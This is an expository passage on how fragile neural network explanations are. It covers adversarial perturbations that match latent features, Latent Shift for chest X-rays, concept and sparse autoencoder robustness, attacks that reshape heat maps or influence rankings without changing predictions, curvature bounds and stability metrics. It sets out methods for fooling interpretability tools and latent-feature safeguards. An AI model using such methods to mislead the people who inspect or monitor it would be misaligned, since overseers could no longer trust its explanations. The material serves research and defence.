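They worked mainly with Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and with the 4,096 features from which it calculates its class scores. On average, the perturbation removed 88% of the distance between source and guide. When they targeted the second convolutional layer instead, a perturbation with the same size limit removed only 34%.

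The search did not use class labels, but the predictions changed anyway. In 100 random pairs, Caffenet never assigned the altered image the source's class, and it assigned the guide's class in 95% of cases. The other networks tested assigned the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

Sabour and colleagues also counted active units, those with an output above zero. Of the units active for either the source or its altered copy, the table gives the share active for both. It compares their method with the older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which tries only to produce a wrong class.

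| Layer | Altered to match another image's features | Altered to get a wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| 3rd convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| 5th convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| Last before the class scores | 12% | 39% |

Both kinds of perturbation change the first layer only slightly and layers near the output much more. After feature matching, the altered image's features were close to those of ordinary images of the guide's class. In 71 of 100 pairs, its three nearest neighbours in Caffenet's feature space were exactly the guide's three. The older attack produced features less typical of natural images. A safeguard that looks for unusual latent features would therefore probably have more trouble detecting feature matching.

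The linear account from the previous section explains this result poorly. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search. The resulting images stayed at 80% or more of the original distance from the guide, even with larger budgets. With the real network, the search could cut the distance to half or less at all but the earliest layers. The network's slopes must change along the way, and the search uses those changes.

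The effect doesn't require training either. The perturbation removed 74% of the distance at the last layer with random weights, and 88% with random orthonormal weights, whose directions don't overlap. The trained network also showed 88%. This agrees with Daniely and Mehalel's theorem on random networks and suggests that much of the effect comes from the architecture.

The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the researchers allowed visible changes. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class, so the match in latent features mostly holds for the network under attack.

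### Changing latent features directly

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) distinguishes pixel-space attacks, which alter the image, from latent-space attacks, which alter a model's internal representation. Latent changes can also help explain predictions. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks et al., 2021) used them to show radiologists what a chest X-ray classifier responds to.

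Their method, Latent Shift, adds an autoencoder to an existing classifier f. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to copy images through a narrow channel. The encoder E compresses a radiograph x into a list of numbers z = E(x), here 4,608 of them, and the decoder D redraws the radiograph from z. Latent Shift then moves z in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z.

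The decoder turns z_λ back into a picture, D(z_λ). With λ = 0, this is the redrawn original. A positive λ exaggerates whatever the classifier uses as evidence for the finding, and a negative λ removes it. For cardiomegaly, the heart grows or shrinks. The researchers joined the pictures for a range of λ values into a short video, and observed that a finding was clearest as it disappeared.

The decoder separates this method from an ordinary adversarial attack. Let g be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels, and let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each redrawn pixel with respect to each coordinate of z. For a small λ, the image changes by approximately λJJᵀg. An ordinary attack follows g, which usually looks like speckle. Multiplying by JJᵀ filters out patterns the decoder cannot produce and leaves coordinated changes such as a wider heart. Cohen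 and colleagues describe their aim as the exact opposite of an adversarial attack.

The autoencoder can also hide evidence that a classifier uses. If the classifier relies on a faint texture that the decoder cannot reproduce, the video will not show it. Passing an image through the autoencoder with no shift lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.12 for patients who had the finding and 0.04 for those who did not. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), one classifier's average prediction for patients with the condition fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The lost evidence may be fine anatomical detail or non-robust features of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues described, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

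The size of the compressed list also matters. When it had too many numbers, the changes became spotty and unrelated to the disease, and when it had too few, small structures such as ribs disappeared.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, tested whether the videos helped. They judged 240 chest X-rays for which a classifier had predicted one of six findings, and half of these predictions were false. Each radiologist saw every case twice, once with three gradient-based attribution maps and once with a Latent Shift map and video. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

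With Latent Shift, confidence in true positives rose by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01), while confidence in false positives rose by 0.04, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The researchers had expected confidence in false positives to fall, which would have made the method useful as a warning, and they saw the result as a sign of possible overconfidence. The gain for true positives is also small compared with the standard deviation of the individual differences (0.95), and some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

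The explanations helped both radiologists notice problems with the model's pneumothorax predictions. One was sure that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because there was a chest tube.

### When is a changed prediction an error?

A pixel change too small to see does not change the correct diagnosis. The patient has the same disease, and a radiologist would report the same findings from both images. Any change to a correct prediction is therefore an error. A change to an incorrect prediction might correct it by luck, but the classifier would still have been inconsistent about the same case.

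This depends on the change being invisible, which a numerical limit on its size doesn't guarantee. The edge of a collapsed lung can be a line only a few grey levels brighter than its surroundings, so a perturbation of 8 grey levels might erase it. The patient would still have a collapsed lung, but the image would no longer show it, and a classifier that stopped detecting it would be correct about the image.

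Changing latent features normally changes the correct prediction too. Suppose a shift in the latent vector z widens the heart on a chest radiograph from 45% to 55% of the width of the chest. Radiologists usually regard a heart as enlarged when it takes up more than half, so a classifier should switch its prediction to "cardiomegaly". Because the altered radiograph doesn't correspond to a real patient, the correct answer has to come from measuring the image or from an expert who reads it without knowing the prediction.

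A latent change reveals an error if the prediction switches while the finding stays the same, for example when the change altered only the image texture or added a chest tube. It also reveals an error if the finding clearly appears or disappears and the prediction does not change. The altered image must also look like a possible radiograph, because a distorted one may have no correct answer.

Guo and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the percentage of altered images that the model misclassifies, which requires a correct label for each altered image. Copying the original image's label is reasonable when the pixel changes are invisible, but after a latent change the copied label may be wrong, so a correct prediction can count as a successful attack.

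The distance moved in latent space does not determine whether the new prediction is correct. In the feature-matching experiment, the latent features moved most of the way to those of another photograph while the picture looked the same, so the new prediction was wrong. Moving a generative model's latent features a similar distance could turn one picture into the other, in which case the new prediction would be correct.

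Some researchers change a classifier's internal features without producing a picture. In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues built a simplified probability model of a network's latent features. They moved one feature at a time into a neighbouring range of values and measured how much the probabilities of the training examples changed. This method can rank features by influence, but it cannot show that a particular prediction is wrong, because without a picture there is no correct answer to compare it with.

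### Explanations in terms of concepts

A heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is but not what it is. Concept-based explanations are meant to identify that evidence by translating latent features into terms such as "striped".

The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Researchers collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The classifier gives a direction in latent space that represents the concept. For each image of a class such as zebras, they then check whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does, and 0.5 means no consistent influence.

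TCAV scores can vary even when the model and the images being explained stay the same. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that changing the random comparison set changes the concept's direction, and therefore the score. With N comparison images, the variance of the measured sensitivity falls roughly as 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink at all. The score depends only on whether each image's sensitivity is positive, so when that sensitivity is zero, the slightest change in direction can change the result for that image. *α-TCAV* (2026) addresses this by replacing the yes-or-no results with smooth scores.

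*GCAV* (2025) reports that the choice of layer also affects the result, and that small changes to the activations at a single layer can significantly alter a concept's importance. These studies show that concept scores are sensitive to how researchers set up the method, but they provide less evidence about the effect of small input changes.

Concept bottleneck models score a list of named concepts, then predict the class from those scores alone. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to small photographs. They measured overlap by dividing the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted image by the number active in either. For a standard model, this overlap fell as low as 0.3 under noise. At that level, two images with 20 active concepts each would share about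 nine.

The researchers' own model arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so that "dog" falls under "animal". Its overlap was 0.3 higher on average than the standard model's, and it was more accurate under 13 of the 15 corruptions. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the standard model because its concept scores are continuous. The researchers had to apply a cut-off to decide which concepts were active, and a tiny change can switch concepts near the cut-off on or off. Many of the corruptions are also easy to see, so this tests ordinary variation rather than invisible changes.

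For language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a much longer list of features (up to 131,000 in the experiments below), only a few of which are active at a time. People or other models then label the features with concepts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in texts that were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long.

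A token chosen to do the most damage left only about 20% to 30% of the most active features in place. Another attack nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. The language model's own activations seemed much less affected. The researchers trained simple classifiers on those activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks increased the rate at which these classifiers missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points.

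That suggests the sparse autoencoder is more fragile than the model it describes, though checking one broad property is a much coarser test than comparing thousands of features. One new word in a ten-word sentence can also change its meaning, and then some of the features should change.

As a fairer test, Li and colleagues had another language model swap one word for a synonym in 50 different ways per text. The swaps barely changed the meaning, but on average only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. None of the individual features that the researchers had singled out switched on or off. However, attacks using a deliberately chosen token switched off about 90% of the individual features they targeted.

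## How can the explanation change when the prediction does not?

It can happen in a model with only two inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how cloudy the left and right lungs look on an X-ray, and the model's score is the higher of the two:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The right-hand form is a small ReLU network with a single unit, which is active when the left lung is cloudier.

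Suppose a model's score is the maximum of two inputs, x₁ for the left lung and x₂ for the right. Changing each input by 0.01, from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the score at 1.00. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because only the larger input affects the maximum. A heat map of the gradient would therefore shift from the left lung to the right.

The table shows the attributions to (x₁, x₂) before and after the change, with a baseline of (0, 0) for the methods that need one.

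| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Integrated gradients flips because x₁ stays above x₂ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99). Every gradient on that line is (1, 0), so their average is also (1, 0).

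A Shapley value averages an input's effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1.00. Adding it after x₂ raises the output only from 0.99 to 1.00. Its Shapley value is (1.00 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505, and swapping the two inputs changes it by just 0.01.

The baseline also affects how much the explanation changes. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), integrated gradients gives (0.50, 0) before the change and about (0.48, 0.02) after it. The line from this baseline to the second point crosses from "x₁ is larger" to "x₂ is larger" only near its end, so most of the gradients that the method averages stay the same. Attribution fragility therefore depends on both the model and the method, including the method's settings.

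The choice of attribution method matters much less in a linear model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) states that gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values for such a model if the baseline is zero. Each feature's attribution is then its weight times its value, so a small input change can alter it only slightly.

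### Is the steadier method better?

Shapley values are not more faithful just because they are steadier in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the result, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". In the lung example, a doctor who asks which lung set the score should get an answer that switches abruptly, because the lung that determines the model's score switches abruptly too.

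Shapley values are not always stable either. They are averages of differences between model outputs, so they can change sharply only where some output does. These outputs include the model's responses to copies of the input with some features set to the baseline. Because deep networks can be very steep, a small input change can greatly alter the outputs for these copies even when the prediction for the full input stays the same.

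Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) proved in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that if a model contains ReLU or maximum functions, its integrated gradients attributions may have no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning no limit on how much they change per unit of input change. In the lung example, inputs of 1.0000 and 0.9999 can swap places with a change of only 0.0001 each, and the attributions flip completely.

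If the gradient itself has a Lipschitz constant L, the attribution to feature i has a constant of at most

M + rL/2,

where M is the steepest slope for that feature and r is the range of values it can take. The factor of one half comes from the averaging. When the input moves by δ, a point halfway along the line from the baseline moves by only δ/2, and points near the baseline hardly move at all.

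### How a small change alters the gradient

For a smooth model, the change in the gradient is approximately

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ.

H is the Hessian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope at pixel i changes as pixel j gets brighter. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so H is zero and the gradient map never changes.

Ghorbani and colleagues use this formula to argue that fragility grows with the number of inputs. They take a model f(x) = g(w·x), which computes one weighted sum and passes it through a curved function g such as the sigmoid. The relative change in every slope is approximately

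(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

As with predictions, w·δ can be as large as ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|. If w has a fixed Euclidean norm, this maximum can grow with the square root of the number of inputs.

The earlier model has 10,000 inputs, weights of ±0.05 and a score of 2.5. Moving every input by 0.001 can raise the score to 3.0, which reduces the slopes of the sigmoid output by 36%. With 100 inputs and a weight vector of the same Euclidean length, the same shift would reduce the slopes by only 4%.

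However, this model cannot show how a heat map changes shape. All its slopes shrink by the same factor, so a map rescaled before display would look the same. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps to sum to one.

Changing the shape takes a model that combines several weighted sums. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x), the gradient is

∇f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ.

Each hidden unit j has a pattern of weights wⱼ over the pixels, and the gradient map is a weighted sum of these patterns. With ReLU, g′ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so a unit adds its whole pattern to the map when it switches on and removes it when it switches off.

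A ReLU unit near its threshold has an output at or close to zero, so switching it on or off barely changes the score. In the lung example, the unit's output falls only from 0.01 to 0, but its pattern (1, −1) disappears from the gradient.

Tiny changes to many pixels can also add up in a unit's weighted sum and switch the unit on or off if it is near its threshold. A deep network has many units, and some of them will be near their thresholds for almost any image.

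Sarpong and Commey note that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, while its gradient is piecewise constant. Where two pieces meet, the prediction is continuous but the gradient jumps. The Hessian H is zero within each piece, so the Hessian formula describes a ReLU network only through a smooth approximation. Attackers also use such an approximation, because they need to know which way to move the input before any unit has switched, and a zero Hessian gives them no direction.

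### Room to move without changing the score

A perturbation δ leaves the score unchanged, to a first approximation, if Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ = 0, where g is the gradient. This condition removes only one dimension from the space of perturbations to search. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so fixing the scores of 1,000 classes still leaves at least 149,528 dimensions.

This freedom is useful to an attacker only if some of those directions change the explanation. In the model with a single weighted sum, the direction that most changes the slopes is also the one that most changes the prediction, so attacking one also attacks the other. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the two directions differ once the model has a hidden layer.

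The score changes fastest along the gradient, which mixes the weight patterns of all the contributing hidden units. If the hidden units' patterns are at right angles to one another, the gradient itself changes fastest along a single pattern, that of the unit with the largest value of |vⱼ g″(wⱼ·x)| × ‖wⱼ‖₂². If 100 units contributed equally to the gradient, the two directions would be about 84 degrees apart.

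They also measured this angle in a trained network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two directions as orthogonal (at right angles). Two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space would also nearly always be close to a right angle, so the result is not evidence that the two measured directions have a special relationship. But it does mean that a search for a different explanation need not move the image towards another class.

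### Disrupting heat maps of photographs

In their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, classified correctly. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They compared each map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels and the ranking of all its pixels before and after a perturbation.

Randomly raising or lowering every pixel's value by ε = 8 changed most of the top 1,000 pixels in the explanation maps. For all three methods, the old and new sets overlapped by less than 30% on average. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%, so the new maps were still related to the old ones.

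Random noise affects the map more than the score because its effects on the score mostly cancel, as in the linear model. A map is a list of separate numbers, so a rise in one does not cancel a fall in another. The typical length of the change in the gradient is ε‖H‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H.

The researchers then chose the perturbations by calculation, in three ways:

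- The top-k attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack concentrates the map on a region that the attacker picks.

Each attack changed the image in up to 300 small steps, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. The researchers then chose the image whose explanation map had changed most from among those that still had the original predicted class. The model's confidence did not change significantly either.

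The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap and the rank correlation much more than random noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disrupt, probably because it averages gradients along a path and a small change to the input leaves many of them intact. In one example, the network correctly classified a picture of a trailer truck before and after a targeted attack, but the attack moved the heat map from the truck to a cloud above it.

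Random noise changed local patches of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape, so a viewer might see much the same picture even when most of the top 1,000 pixels are different. Ghorbani and colleagues found that movement of the map's centre of mass best matched people's impression of change. By that measure, the mass-centre attack had the largest effect, and integrated gradients was again the most robust method.

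CIFAR-10 images, which have only 32 × 32 pixels, were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. The researchers see this as support for their argument about the number of inputs, but the evidence is weak because the CIFAR-10 experiment also used a different network, with an accuracy of only 73%.

Both maps in each pair correctly describe the network's slopes at their own input, so it is debatable whether the method or the model is at fault.

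### Explanations that point to training examples

Some explanations list the training examples that most affected a prediction, instead of scoring pixels. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to deep networks in 2017, estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a given training example had more weight in training. The formula is

influence of example i = −∇L(test image)ᵀ × K⁻¹ × ∇L(example i).

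Here L is the loss, K is the Hessian of the average training loss, and all derivatives are with respect to the network's weights rather than the pixels. The last two factors estimate how the weights would shift if example i counted for more, and the first converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test image.

Only the first factor depends on the test image. Ghorbani and colleagues trained just the last layer of an Inception v3 network on 1,000 images of roses and sunflowers. In such a model, the first factor is the image's latent features multiplied by the size of the model's error, so the ranking of the training examples depends on the direction of those features. The feature-matching experiments showed that invisible changes to the pixels can change latent features a lot.

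The attack took a single step in the direction that most reduced the influence of the three most influential training images. Across 200 test images, an average of only two of the original five most influential training images remained in the top five at ε = 8. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise changed the influences much less, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 even at ε ≈ 10.

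In one case, the most influential training images for a picture of a sunflower were other sunflowers and yellow petals. After the perturbation, the network was even more confident that the picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential images were now pink and red roses. A doctor who checks a diagnosis against similar past cases would face the same problem if the software chose those cases with influence functions.

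### Choosing the new explanation in advance

An attacker who can only disrupt a heat map may leave one that looks strange. The 2019 experiment by Dombrowski and colleagues, which gave a picture of a dog the heat map of a cat, shows that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. Their search minimises

‖h(x + δ) − h*‖² + γ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖².

In this formula, h is the attribution map, h* is the target map and F is the list of the network's outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps every output, not just the winning class's, near its original value. γ sets the balance between the two terms.

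In one experiment, researchers tested six attribution methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, mainly on the VGG-16 network. For each method, they drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. They used the attribution map of one photograph in each pair as a target and altered the other photograph, in up to 1,500 steps, to make its map match. The new maps closely resembled their targets, while the median change in the network's outputs was on the order of 0.001.

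ReLU made the search difficult because its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a step-by-step search gets no signal about how to change the gradient. The researchers replaced it during the search with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

softplus(t) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βt)).

A larger β makes the bend sharper and closer to that of ReLU. The finished images were tested on the original ReLU network, so the manipulated maps are not a side effect of the smoothing.

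Results for the gradient method were comparable on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and manipulation also worked on relevance maps for CIFAR-10. The target need not come from a photograph. In one demonstration, the heat map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

Unlike Ghorbani and colleagues, they set no limit on how much each pixel could change. They measured how similar the images were afterwards and describe the changes as hardly perceptible. We therefore cannot tell from the two experiments which attack changes explanations more when both have the same limit on perturbation size.

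Because an attacker can choose the target map, they could pick one that looks medically sensible. A heat map centred on the heart would then be poor evidence that a model had used the heart to predict cardiomegaly.

### Why curvature limits the change

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the gradient can change while the output stays exactly the same. All the inputs with a given output form a surface. With two input features, this surface is a curve, like a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour, so its direction changes along the contour only where the contour bends.

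Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length, so that only its direction counts. For two inputs p and q on the same surface, the theorem states that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖₂ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q).

The distance d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the inputs, and λ_max is the largest principal curvature nearby, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient's direction turns per unit of distance along the surface.

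The gradient's direction can turn no faster than the maximum curvature allows, so its total turn is at most that maximum rate times the distance. Similarly, a car that can turn by at most 2 degrees per metre cannot change its heading by more than 20 degrees over 10 metres, whatever route it takes.

The theorem applies to networks with softplus units, in a region where the surface is connected and the gradient never gets shorter than some positive length. The proof has four steps:

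1. The network's weights and β give an upper limit on the size of the Hessian.
2. Bending along the surface depends on the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so this also limits how much the surface bends in any direction.
3. The largest principal curvature is therefore at most βC, where C is a constant that depends on the weights.
4. Adding up the turning along the shortest path gives the bound.

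In the lung example, the contour max(x₁, x₂) = 1 has a vertical part and a horizontal part that meet in a square corner at (1, 1). The gradient is constant along each part and turns abruptly by 90 degrees at the corner. The curvature there is infinite, so the theorem's bound does not limit how much the gradient can change.

Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner in the contour. With β = 10, the contour's curvature is at most 7.1. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are about 0.014 apart along the contour, so the direction n can change by at most about 0.10 between them. The gradient moves from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525), which changes n by almost exactly 0.10. The smoothing also raises the output at both points from 1.00 to about 1.06.

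With β = 1,000, the curvature reaches 707 and the bound exceeds 10, which is uninformative because two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2. The gradient again almost completely reverses direction. This dependence on β is why smoothing is one of the proposed remedies.

If the surface of constant output folds back on itself, two images that differ by only a small perturbation can be far apart along the surface. The bound then allows a large change in the explanation even if the curvature is moderate.

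Like the Lipschitz product for predictions, this is only an upper limit, set here by the largest curvature anywhere in the neighbourhood. The theorem covers only the direction of the plain gradient. The experiments also manipulated layer-wise relevance propagation, for which the researchers expect similar theory to hold.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, later gave a simpler bound that also allows the output to change. The difference between the gradients at two inputs is the sum of the small changes in the gradient along a path from one input to the other, so its size is at most the largest Frobenius norm of the Hessian times the length of the path. The path can be a straight line, so its length is ‖δ‖₂ and no longer depends on folds in the surface.

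The bound uses the Hessian's Frobenius norm, which makes it looser in high dimensions. If the Hessian turned every perturbation into a gradient change as long as the perturbation itself, its Frobenius norm would be 388 for a model with 150,528 inputs, and the bound would be 388 times too high.

### Ordinary noise and newer networks

In the same work, Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. As the noise increased, the heat maps changed much faster than accuracy fell. The next figures are for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, or about 6 grey levels. They give the average correlation between the original map and the new one, where 1 would mean that they match perfectly:

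| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its steadiness may not be a strength, because a map that hardly depends on the model is unlikely to change much when the model's gradient does. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation among the methods that fail a basic check, because its maps stay largely the same even after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers.

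Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most stable method under noise, but the 2019 attack could make its maps match an unrelated target. Stability under random noise is therefore not enough to show that an explanation or a prediction is safe from manipulation.

Most of these experiments used networks from before 2018. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested integrated gradients on six ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and the recent convolutional network MobileNetV4, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They applied 50 random perturbations to each of 100 images and recorded the largest shift in the map. For calculated changes, they ran a 100-step search from three starting points, with the same limit on how much each input value could change and the predicted class held fixed.

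The table gives the Euclidean length of the shift. Attribution scales differ between networks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Network | Random changes | Calculated changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 2.04 | 3.0 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 1.27 | 3.7 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 2.0 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 1.29 | 2.8 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 2.2 |

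Calculated changes moved the maps further than random changes did in every network, but only by a factor of about two to four. The gap is usually far larger for predictions. The smaller gap for maps fits the cancellation argument, since random noise already damages a map considerably.

A second measure divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input. For ViT-Base, a vision transformer, this ratio was about 21 for random changes and 52 for calculated ones. A random change equal to 1% of the input's length could therefore alter the map by about 21% of the map's length. The ratio was higher for calculated changes in five of the six networks. The exception was EVA-02, at 134 for random changes and 66 for calculated ones, which suggests that the measure is rather unsteady.

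Myana and colleagues attribute the instability to irregular gradients and excess curvature that standard training does not remove. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs correct, but the usual objective has no term for how smoothly the gradient varies between nearby inputs. Two networks can therefore predict equally well while one has much more fragile explanations than the other.

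## How is the sensitivity of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure sensitivity by computing the attributions for an input and for slightly altered copies of it, then reducing the differences to one number. They choose which copies to try, how to compare the attributions, and whether to report the average change or the largest. These choices can determine which attribution method looks most stable.

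### Comparing two maps

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring features that remain in the top k after the perturbation. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which tests explanations for software that detects network intrusions, uses a stricter variant called Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity divides the number of features in both top-k lists by the number in at least one of them. Two top-five lists that share three features score 60% by top-k intersection and 43% by Jaccard similarity.

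Rank correlation compares the order of all the features in two maps. Spearman's version is the correlation between the two sets of ranks, and it ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines Kendall's version as the proportion of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order.

Other measures use the scores themselves. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores, so it ignores their overall size. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the largest change in the attributions h(x) within a radius r:

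max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂.

The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divides by the size of the perturbation before taking the maximum:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂.

The table shows these measures for the lung example, where the score is the higher of two inputs and the inputs change from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). Attributions are scaled to length 1, and the radius for maximum sensitivity is 0.01 per input.

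| Measure | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 intersection | 0% | 0% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Lipschitz ratio for this pair | 100 | 1.4 |

The last row divides the row above by 0.0141, the distance between the two inputs. Both methods get the worst possible result on the rank measures, although each Shapley value changed by only 0.01 before scaling.

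Maximum sensitivity also depends on the scale of the attribution map, because multiplying every attribution by ten makes the sensitivity ten times larger. The formula that Myana and colleagues give does not correct for this. On ResNet101, their variant of integrated gradients, ERIG, scores 0.000086, about 8,000 times lower than the original method's 0.69. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) introduced relative input stability, a ratio of percentage changes, to compare methods whose attributions have different ranges. On that measure, ERIG's advantage is only 28-fold. Most of the 8,000-fold gap therefore probably comes from ERIG's attributions being smaller rather than more stable.

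### When a harmless shift looks like a large change

Suppose a heat map highlights the edge of a bone as a line 4 pixels wide and 250 pixels long. If the line moves 4 pixels sideways, none of the original top 1,000 pixels stay in the top 1,000, but a doctor would see the same edge. A solid block of 32 × 32 pixels that moves the same distance keeps 88% of its pixels. Top-k intersection therefore penalises thin, detailed maps more than smooth ones. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance have the same weakness because they also compare maps pixel by pixel.

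Rank correlation can also give too much weight to the background. For example, a map of 224 × 224 pixels might have 1,000 pixels with high scores and 49,176 with scores close to zero. If a perturbation leaves the top 1,000 unchanged but randomly shuffles the order of the rest, Spearman's correlation drops to about 0.06.

This may be why, in experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels with others without changing the overall shape of the maps much. Their centre-of-mass measure tolerates small shifts, but it misses changes that balance out, such as credit moving from the middle of the chest to both sides equally.

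### Searching for the largest change

A computer cannot try every perturbation within the radius, so researchers often sample some at random and report the largest change they find. That number cannot exceed the true maximum.

In the lung example, suppose each input can move by up to 0.006 from (1.00, 0.99). The gradient flips if the right lung's input exceeds the left's, which requires a relative shift of more than 0.01 out of a possible 0.012. One in 72 random perturbations causes this flip. A test with 50 random perturbations would miss it about half the time, giving a maximum sensitivity of 0 instead of 1.41.

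Images have thousands of inputs, so a random perturbation is even less likely to point in a harmful direction. Even the random test requires a lot of computation. Myana and colleagues used 50 random perturbations for each of 100 images. At 200 gradient evaluations per map, that takes a million passes through the network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst perturbation with an optimisation routine, using up to 200 evaluations of each attribution method. They allowed only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower, so their results may understate how unstable those two are. In one example, a network identified a photograph and its altered copy as a bull mastiff with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps were very different.

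A search can miss the worst case too, so it gives only a lower limit on how much the explanation can change. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) calculates an upper limit instead.

Another problem with the local Lipschitz estimate is that it can be arbitrarily large for inputs close to a tie. The gradient's ratio is 100 for the pair in the table, but moving just past the tie at (0.995, 0.995) causes the same flip with half the perturbation, so the ratio is almost 200. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded.

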